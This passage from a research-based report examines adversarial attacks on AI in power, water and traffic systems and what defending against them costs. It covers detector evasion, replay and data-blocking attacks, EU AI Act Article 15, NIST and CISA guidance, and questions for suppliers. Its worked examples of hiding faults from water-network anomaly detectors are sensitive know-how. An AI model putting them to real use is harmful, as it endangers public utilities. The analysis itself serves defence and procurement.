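With eight values altered, the plan allowed for 2,822 kilowatts (kW) in that section at the second stage of recovery, only 22 kW less than actual demand. The plan failed because the units that balance supply and demand could not change their output fast enough. A forecast error of 21 kW had done no harm at the first stage, when those units could adjust their output freely. The effect of an attack therefore depends on how much flexibility the network has as well as on the forecast error. Chao and colleagues recommend keeping more of that flexibility in reserve during recovery, but they do not calculate what this would cost.

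In *The Dark Side of Digital Twins*, Homaei, González Morales and colleagues (2025) attacked two versions of a model that forecasts consumption for a Spanish water network. When the attacker could shift each input by 1% of its range, the average error rose from 24.4% to 32.8% in one version and from 25.0% to 35.7% in the other. A utility whose forecasts are normally wrong by a quarter presumably stores enough water to cope with large errors, so its customers might not notice the attack.

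### The price of a more robust forecast

An attacker can also block data, which takes less effort than altering it. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (Xu and Teng, 2023) studies a model that forecasts a city's electricity demand from the date, the time and six weather measurements. The attacker chooses which weather measurements to block, and the operator replaces them with zeros or their averages.

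Adversarial training generally reduced the effect of this attack on the forecasts by more than half. When no data was missing, the defence raised the average error from 6.07% to 6.88% if the model had trained with averages in place of missing values, and to 6.95% if it had trained with zeros. Weather data also goes missing when equipment fails, so the defence has some value even without an attack.

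A utility would have to buy more reserve power, which generators hold back in case demand differs from the forecast, to cover the extra error. *Operation-Adversarial Scenario Generation* (2021) prices reserve at $20 per MW in its model of a power system. For a city with an average demand of 1,000 MW, the defence adds 8 to 9 MW to the average error. If the $20 applies to every hour, the extra reserve would cost about $160 to $180 an hour, or roughly $1.5 million a year. The real cost could be higher, because reserves have to cover unusually large errors as well as average ones.

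Xu and Teng's model does not use recent demand, which may explain why its error is about four times that of the Swiss models. A more accurate forecasting model that relies less on the weather might lose less accuracy from adversarial training.

*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a detection defence for demand forecasts. Six small models examine different features of the recent readings and the forecast, and another model combines their findings to accept or reject the readings. If it rejects them, the system finds a similar period in the same customer's past data and uses it to decide how much to smooth them. This repair reduced the difference between attacked and original readings by up to 83%.

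The detector's F1 score stayed above 0.91 across three energy datasets and two attacks. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are genuine, so it does not give the false-alarm rate. If both shares were 91% and half the test data came from attacks, the detector would wrongly reject 9% of normal readings, which would mean about two false alarms a day for a utility that checks its data every hour.

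False alarms could be most harmful in unusual weather. Shi and colleagues point out that a detector may mistake a heatwave's effect on demand for an attack. If the system then smoothed away part of a real increase, the forecast would be too low just when the utility needed more power. To reduce this risk, the researchers designed their detector to judge each change in context and trained it on varied patterns of demand.

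The defence took 7.95 milliseconds on average, and 14.50 at most, to detect and repair false measurements. An industry standard allows 16 milliseconds for some control messages, but that limit includes the time to send the message, and the slowest case leaves only 1.5 milliseconds for sending.

### Training a voltage controller on false readings

Solar panels make voltage harder to control because their output changes with the sunlight. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) trained a reinforcement-learning controller on the standard test network that Chao's group used, with 20 solar installations added. Every hour the controller reads the voltages, the batteries' charge and the equipment settings. It then sets the solar panels' inverters, the batteries, the capacitor banks (which support the voltage when switched on) and the tap changers (which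 adjust transformers in small steps). Its reward is reduced for voltages outside the permitted range, changes to equipment settings and energy lost in the wires. All the rewards are negative, so closer to zero is better.

The voltage is allowed to vary by 5% either side of normal, and the attacker can change each reading by up to 10%. A voltage at the lower limit can therefore appear to be at the upper limit, which could lead the controller to reduce it further. The attack is white-box but alters only the readings, so the controller's reward still depends on the real voltages.

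The researchers trained one controller without attacks, one with attacks generated by the one-step fast gradient sign method and one with attacks generated by 20-step PGD. Training lasted 9,000 simulated days. Attacks began after the first 1,000 days so that the controller could learn how the network normally behaves. They then occurred with a probability of one half. The table gives results for 50 test days.

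| Training | Reward, no attack | Reward, one-step attack | Voltage violations, one-step attack | Reward, PGD attack | Voltage violations, PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | −7.11 | −23.34 | 3,000 | −19.96 | 5,437 |
| One-step attack | −6.88 | −9.43 | 0 | −10.35 | 257 |
| PGD | −6.73 | −9.16 | 0 | −8.49 | 0 |

The controller trained with PGD kept every voltage within limits under both attacks, and without an attack its reward was about 5% better than the undefended controller's. The undefended controller learned more slowly and finished training with the lowest reward. Chung and Zhang suggest that training only on normal conditions exposed it to too few difficult situations. On this evidence, adversarial training avoids the loss of clean accuracy usual in image classifiers.

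However, the undefended controller was a weak baseline. Even with accurate readings, it broke the voltage limits 650 times in 50 days, or about once every two hours. The PGD-trained controller never broke them when attacked with false readings, so the equipment could evidently keep the voltages within limits. The undefended controller should have been able to do the same with accurate readings. Its failure suggests poor training, and a better-trained version might have matched or beaten the PGD-trained controller when there was no attack.

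A fairer comparison would include an undefended controller that trained for longer or with better settings. Another controller could train on random errors of the same size as the attacks, which would show whether the attacks themselves helped or just the greater variety of situations. The study also does not compare its results with conventional voltage control, and its tests use variations on only three daily demand patterns.

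For the undefended controller, PGD caused 81% more voltage violations than the one-step attack but reduced the reward less. A utility should therefore ask for the number of violations as well as the reward.

The study reports one drawback of adversarial training, extra switching. The PGD-trained controller made 8.69 switching actions an hour under the one-step attack, compared with 6.24 under PGD, the attack it had trained on. That is about 40% more, or nearly 60 extra actions a day. Tap changers and capacitor switches have moving contacts that wear out, so frequent switching means they need maintenance and replacement sooner. Changing an inverter's setting causes no such wear, but the study gives only a total for all the equipment, so it is unclear how many of the extra actions cause wear.

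These figures compare the defended controller with itself under two attacks. Chung and Zhang do not report how often the undefended controller switched, or how often either controller switched in normal operation. A few hours of extra switching would add little wear if it happens only during attacks. If the defended controller also switches more on ordinary days, the added wear would build up over the life of the equipment.

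Other learned models for power networks do lose accuracy when defended. *QSTAformer* (2025) used adversarial training on a classifier that predicts whether voltages will remain stable after a disturbance, and the classifier's accuracy fell by up to 5%. A wrong prediction could leave operators unprepared for a voltage collapse or prompt them to take unnecessary emergency action.

### Hiding a fault from an anomaly detector

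An attacker who interferes with a pump or valve disturbs the readings, so many water utilities could benefit from software that learns what normal readings look like. A common type of detector uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the readings and then tries to reconstruct them. Because it has seen only normal operation, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly. The detector calculates

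average over all sensors of (reconstructed reading − reported reading)²

and raises an alarm if the result stays above a threshold for long enough.

An attacker can hide a fault by changing the reported readings until the average squared error across all sensors falls below the detector's alarm threshold. Changing a few readings may be enough, because a fault often disturbs only a few sensors. Suppose a network has 82 sensors and an alarm threshold of 0.01. Three sensors near the fault each have a squared error of 0.4, and the other 79 each have 0.002. The average is about 0.017, so the detector raises an alarm. If the attacker makes two of the three disturbed sensors look normal, the average falls to about 0.007 and the alarm stops, even though the third sensor still shows the fault.

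Physical laws connect the readings, so changing one also changes the values the detector predicts for the others. If 30 litres a second flow into a tank and 20 flow out, the tank gains 6 cubic metres in ten minutes. With a base of 20 square metres, its level should rise by 30 centimetres. If an attacker hides the rise by reporting a constant level, that report contradicts the flow readings. To remove the contradiction, the attacker also has to control a flow sensor, and the false flow may then conflict with readings elsewhere.

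Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, measured how much these connections limit an attacker. They tested three attacks on data from WADI, a small working water network at a university in Singapore, and BATADAL, a simulated network with 43 sensors. The first replays readings from an earlier, normal day. The second, a white-box attack, adjusts the readings to get past the detector. The third, a black-box attack, uses its own autoencoder to make abnormal readings look normal. The table shows the percentage of attack time that the detector flagged.

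| Readings the attacker can change | Concealment | WADI | BATADAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 68 | 60 |
| All | Replay | 7 | 0 |
| All | White-box | 7 | 14 |
| All | Black-box | 31 | 14 |
| Those from one local controller | Replay | 64 | 36 |
| Those from one local controller | White-box | 12 | 34 |
| Those from one local controller | Black-box | 36 | 34 |

Replay works well if the attacker can replace every reading, but on WADI it hid almost nothing when the attacker controlled only one part of the network, because the replayed readings looked normal on their own but did not match the rest. The white-box attack did much better. Erba and colleagues report that changing the readings from four of WADI's 82 sensors could reduce detection from 68% to 12%.

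Researchers who tested replay attacks concluded that replaying old sensor readings fails to hide an attack, and can trigger more alarms, unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the sensors. Their results are more mixed, since replaying the readings from one BATADAL controller reduced detection from 60% to 36%. How much an attacker can hide therefore depends on which sensors the attacker controls as well as how many.

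In a live test on WADI, the detector flagged four out of five disturbances when the researchers did not hide them, and none when they used the white-box or black-box attack. However, the researchers gave themselves control of every reading and simulated the changes to the data, so the test shows that concealment can work in real time, but not that an attacker could easily gain the necessary access.

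Other research on SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, found that attackers needed to change an average of only 2.87 of 12 sensors to hide real attacks, according to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026). The paper notes that both this result and the one from Erba's group assume an attacker who can rewrite the values that field equipment reports.

### What better detection would cost

A more sensitive detector would raise more false alarms, which are already frequent. With the settings that Erba's group used, the WADI detector gave false alarms for about 1% of normal operating time, or 14 minutes a day. In the live test, it raised two ten-minute false alarms in seven hours, a rate of about seven a day.

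Staff may stop trusting such alarms because real attacks are rare. In the WADI test data, an attack was under way for 77% of the time the detector was in alarm, but that data contained 15 attacks in two days. If a utility suffered one hour of attacks a year, the detector would be in alarm for about 40 minutes of that hour and for some 88 hours when there was no attack, so less than 1% of its alarm time would coincide with an attack.

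A utility can also check readings against physical rules, but it needs enough meters to do so. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) found nine such rules for SWaT, three of which compare the water entering and leaving part of the system. The nine rules covered 20 of 35 known attacks, while seven rules for WADI covered only 3 of 14. WADI did not meter consumers' use, so the researchers could not find a reliable rule for how much water should remain.

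Rules learned statistically from normal data can also restrict an attacker. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), an attack that had to preserve learned relationships between sensors succeeded 91.2% of the time on SWaT but only 25.6% on WADI. WADI's readings may therefore contain useful patterns that do not correspond to a simple physical law. A detector that relies on those patterns could raise false alarms when the utility changes how it runs the network, since the patterns may change too.

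Authenticating sensor messages would stop an attacker from altering them on the way to the control room. Erba and colleagues note that this would add to the cost of normal operations and that many utilities have decades-old equipment that cannot support it. An attacker who breaks into the computer running the detector could still change the readings after they arrive. Extra meters also have continuing maintenance costs, but a utility can use them to find leaks too, so protection against attacks does not have to justify the whole expense.

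## The evidence and legal duties behind trust in city AI

The break-even calculation for image classifiers needs an estimate of how often people attack a city's systems, but public records contain little evidence for making that estimate. European law requires some AI suppliers to guard against adversarial inputs but does not define how much protection is enough. The evidence a city asks for before it buys is therefore important.

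### Recorded attacks

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incidents that stemmed from adversarial examples. Their search is now more than three years old, and the database includes only incidents that someone noticed and reported. Drivers and engineers might mistake a traffic jam caused by false vehicle messages for an ordinary one.

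*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes several real-world cases, none involving traffic, power or water. The case closest to a public service involves ID.me. Several US state agencies used the company's face-recognition checks for unemployment claims. In the second half of 2020, the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool those checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. The figure covers all detected attempts, whether or not they succeeded. In a later case, federal prosecutors said that a man in New Jersey had used wigs to get fake driving licences accepted as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The taxonomy's malware examples are all demonstrations by researchers.

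Ahmad and colleagues list AI failures from 2016 onwards to show why smart cities need to study security. Several involved no attacker, such as the 2016 crash in which a Tesla confused the white side of a truck with the sky. Others were tests, including one in which a Chinese security laboratory made a Tesla swerve into the wrong lane by slightly altering the lane markings. Users did attack Microsoft's chatbot, getting it to post offensive messages within hours of its release. The accidents show how much harm a model's errors can do, but they don't show how often people attack models.

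An absence of reported cases could mean that attacks are rare or that nobody recognises them. A city could narrow this uncertainty by comparing several months of vehicle messages with counts from the detectors under its roads, to see how many reported vehicles never reached the stop line. Faulty radios and drivers who turned off early would explain some of the mismatches, so the total would be a rough upper limit on how often anyone had faked a vehicle.

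### Why attackers may prefer simpler methods

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics against machine learning, and that security staff have therefore given low priority to defences against sophisticated ones. Part of their evidence comes from a security company's detector of phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples, which were left to human experts. Most were unlike anything in its training data. Among a small subset of the others, the researchers found evasion techniques known for decades. In their summary of the case, Vassilev and colleagues give 4,600 uncertain samples, 100 of them adversarial, and mention cropping, masking and blurring of images.

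The researchers attribute this to attackers choosing whatever method takes the least money and effort. Research papers usually measure an attack's effort by the number of queries it makes, which can be misleading. In a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

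A complete system can also be harder to attack than the model inside it. Facebook's spam filter, another of Apruzzese and colleagues' cases, has several layers that mix learned models with other methods. The first layers block mass attempts, so few messages reach the deep-learning model at the end, and the sender gets no immediate answer. Someone wearing patterned clothes to evade a city's cameras likewise cannot tell whether the control room received an alarm. An attacker can study a traffic signal more easily, because everyone at the junction can see which approach gets the green light.

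Apruzzese and colleagues' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about software that looks for intruders in network traffic. Outsiders don't have such a model's gradients, the system isn't built for them to query, and they have to keep many related features consistent. The paper treats blind changes, which need no knowledge of the model, as the practical threat. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of recorded gradient attacks rather than doing its own search.

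This argument is only partly reassuring for a city, because attackers can also falsify sensor data without gradients. At the simulated Cologne junction, exaggerating the queue did as much damage as a white-box attack with the same limits. Replaying old readings also worked well against the water-network detectors if the attacker controlled every sensor. If attackers prefer simple methods, a city should prioritise checking where its data comes from over adversarial training against faint, carefully computed changes. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common.

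Anyone can spray paint over a camera lens, but the operator will see a black picture and send someone to clean it. An adversarial pattern leaves the camera apparently working, so it is most useful to an attacker who needs the failure to go unnoticed.

The easiest method of attack may also change. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies predict, without giving figures, that AI-enabled attacks on existing computer and control systems will increase as organisations deploy more AI. If AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions by themselves, make it easier to break into a network, fabricating readings from inside will become easier relative to designing a pattern to fool a camera. The water-network studies assume that the attacker can already rewrite readings,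 which would be more realistic if break-ins became easier.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to be protected against adversarial inputs. In the text adopted in 2024, these include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component either performs a safety function or could endanger people or property if it failed.

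An AI system does not fall into this class just because a traffic department uses it. Software that holds cars at a red light while a pedestrian is still crossing would probably qualify, but software that forecasts next year's traffic for planners probably would not. A learned signal controller is harder to classify. Where separate hardware prevents conflicting green lights, as in I-SIG, a supplier could argue that only the hardware performs a safety function. A city could reply that the controller also affects safety, because long queues delay ambulances.

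A 2026 amendment changed the timetable for the high-risk duties, so a supplier may not yet have to comply when a city signs a contract. The city can write the same requirements into the contract, even for systems outside the high-risk class.

### What Article 15 requires

The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. The duty concerns how a system is designed and developed, so it falls mainly on the supplier. Laws on number plates instead restrict motorists, who might fool the camera.

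The Act uses "robustness" differently from most machine-learning research. In Article 15 it mainly concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as a broken sensor or an unexpected action by a user. Adversarial inputs come under cybersecurity, where the supplier has to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A buyer therefore needs to ask about both robustness and cybersecurity, because a supplier could describe its traffic camera as robust if it works in fog, without having tested it against an attacker.

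The article sets no minimum for accuracy or resistance to attack. Suppliers must state the system's accuracy, and the measures they used for it, in the instructions for use, but the text does not require them to state its accuracy under attack. On a literal reading, the supplier of a sign classifier could declare its accuracy on unaltered signs and leave out how often it misreads signs with adversarial patches.

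*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. There are reasonable arguments for not setting a numerical robustness threshold. A limit of 8 brightness steps per pixel can't be applied to a false message about a queue, and a fixed figure could become too lenient as attacks improve. But without one, a supplier can choose a weak attack, report a good score and call the result appropriate. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, which could eventually make this harder.

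The same article allows suppliers to achieve robustness through backup systems or fail-safe plans. For a traffic signal, the backup could be ordinary timing, which adds no delay while the learned controller is working properly.

Suppliers of systems that keep learning in service also have to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a signal controller gives a side street very little green time. Drivers start to avoid the street, its traffic falls, and the controller learns from the new figures to give it even less. This can happen without an attacker, but someone who sent false reports for a few weeks could also start the process, and its effects could continue after the reports stopped.

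### What official guidance adds

The NIST taxonomy covers attack methods in much more detail than Article 15 does. It classifies attacks by the kind of AI, the stage at which the attacker intervenes, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. On traffic signals, an attack on availability would try to make the system useless, for example by causing gridlock. An attack on integrity might obtain more green time for one road, and an attack on privacy might recover details of people's journeys from a model trained on journey data.

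Vassilev and colleagues consider three kinds of defence promising: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a network's answers for every input within a stated limit. It needs too much computing to work well for large networks, and it cannot handle every operation that networks use. They also report research showing that detecting adversarial inputs is as difficult as building a model that resists them. Roadside cameras may help a traffic signal avoid this difficulty by providing an independent check on vehicle reports.

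Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on its circumstances. CISA and its partners give more practical advice on operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment, and mention automated traffic flow as an example. They suggest that operators first ask whether an established technology would meet the need. They advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

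| | Article 15 | NIST taxonomy | CISA guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding for high-risk systems once the duties apply | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Adversarial inputs | Requires countermeasures where appropriate | Classifies attacks and the limits of defences | Advises operators to include them in threat models |
| Required resistance to attack | "Appropriate", with no figure | None | None, but operators should set limits for returning to non-AI control |

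Some of the advice needs adapting to traffic. CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved. A controller that chooses a phase every 10 seconds makes 8,640 choices a day at each junction, too many for people to approve individually. Staff could instead approve changes to the software, set the shortest and longest green times, and decide when the controller may run.

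The two sets of guidance also partly conflict over retraining. CISA and its partners recommend continuously updating models with new operating data, because a model can become less accurate as conditions change. Vassilev and colleagues warn that retraining can help an attacker. Industrial anomaly detectors often learn from recent readings, so an attacker who slowly feeds them readings like those of a corrupted sensor can train them to accept an attack as normal. A city can get some of the benefits of both approaches by testing each retrained model on a fixed set of old data that nobody can alter, and keeping the previous version ready to restore.

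### What to ask a traffic supplier

Suppose a city wants to buy learned signal control for 200 junctions, with a detector that flags false vehicle reports. The supplier should first provide a written threat model that covers the whole system, not only the neural network, as Apruzzese and colleagues recommend. It should state whether the attacker has one vehicle's radio, can pose as 20 vehicles, or has access to a roadside cabinet, because simulated damage differed greatly between such cases. It should also estimate the money and working time each attack would take, and list the attacks the supplier has not tested. The city can then estimate how likely each attack is for a break-even calculation.

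The performance figures should separate the effect of the defence from the effect of the new controller. If a city's present signals cause 100 hours of delay, and the new controller would reduce this to 80 without the defence but 85 with it, the defence adds about 6% to delay in normal traffic. The city would not see this if the supplier advertised only the drop from 100 to 85. It needs all three figures for the same traffic, each with and without an attack, and its present signals should have up-to-date timings. If the system also uses cameras, the supplier should report the network's accuracy on images that haven't been attacked, with and without the defence.

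The city should choose an independent team to run the attack tests and give it full details of the defence, so that it can adapt its attacks to that defence. The team should report the hours it worked, the access it had and every attempt, including those that failed. Even if an attack fails in 300 independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 1%. At a junction that makes a new plan every minute, an attacker with a 1% chance on each plan would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in an hour. The trials also don't cover attacks that the team did not think of, so the city could offer a reward to outsiders who find one.

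Results should cover individual junctions and approaches as well as the whole network, because a network average can hide serious local errors. If 200 equally busy junctions each have an average wait of 30 seconds and an attack raises it to 180 seconds at one beside a hospital, the network average rises by only 0.75 seconds. The contract could name the junctions that matter most, such as those near hospitals, fire stations and level crossings, and set a limit for each.

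CISA and its partners advise comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real events. In this example, the detector checks one signal plan a minute at each junction, or 288,000 a day in total. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 2,880 false alarms a day. If someone attacked one junction for an hour each month and the detector caught every false plan, only about one alarm in 1,440 would be genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 144,000 checks.

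The detector could wait for three alarms in a row before alerting anyone. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce false alerts to about one every three or four days across the city. They are unlikely to be independent, because one honest vehicle stopped in an odd place can trigger several in a row. Waiting would also give an attacker three plans before anyone responded. The supplier should therefore measure false alarms on the city's own roads over several weeks, and state whether each alarm only makes the controller ignore a report or also requires staff to act.

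Testing can follow the order that CISA and its partners recommend, first on separate test equipment, then on realistic hardware, and only then at live junctions. Once the system is running, the operator should log what the controller received and what it decided, and mark which actions were the AI's and which were staff's. An investigator could then check whether a jam followed false reports. The supplier should repeat the attack tests after every significant update, because a new version can fail where the old one worked.

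The city also needs written limits that determine when signals switch back to ordinary timing, and evidence that the switch works. If the limits depend only on vehicle reports, an attacker who falsifies those reports can hide the problem. At least one limit should use an independent measurement, such as queue length from a roadside camera. Engineers should practise the switch at a busy time and record how long it takes and how much delay it causes. They should repeat the exercise after installation, because CISA and its partners warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills to manage without it.

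Some of these demands need to be in the contract. CISA and its partners suggest that suppliers disclose which AI features a product contains, where the models run and what software they include. Suppliers should also tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action. The operator should control when AI features are switched on, and should ask whether the equipment can work without a constant connection to the supplier. These terms are easiest to obtain before the city has paid. They do not reduce clean accuracy, although a supplier may charge for them.

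### What robustness tests cannot answer

A traffic system could pass all these tests and still be a poor choice for a city. Ahmad and colleagues argue that security, interpretability and ethical problems hinder successful AI in smart cities, and that solving one can help or worsen another. Interpretability means that people can understand why a model made a decision. In *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics*, Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues (2026) consider continuous monitoring of accuracy, robustness, fairness and privacy fundamental to trust in transport AI.

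These aims can conflict when a system explains its decisions. If a traffic-light controller displays that it held a green light because of 20 reported vehicles, an engineer can check the camera and see that the road is empty, but an attacker can also learn which false report will work. Ahmad and colleagues note both effects. A city could give its engineers detailed explanations and publish less detailed ones, but residents would then have less information to use in challenging a decision. CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for operational technology.

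An overall robustness score also does not show which people the errors affect. Ahmad and colleagues cite a commercial system that was 31.4% less accurate at classifying the gender of dark-skinned women than of light-skinned men. Vassilev and colleagues write that robustness and fairness can conflict. Suppose a pedestrian detector serves a crossing where 50 of every 1,000 people use wheelchairs. If a defence lowers detection of wheelchair users from 96% to 80% and leaves everyone else's unchanged, overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 percentage points. The city would see the problem only if the supplier reported results for each group and the test footage included enough wheelchair users to measure the drop.

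The logs that help investigators find false vehicle reports can conflict with privacy, because they also record where people drive. A robustness test can measure how much this data improves detection, but elected officials and the people whose movements it records should decide whether the city collects it.
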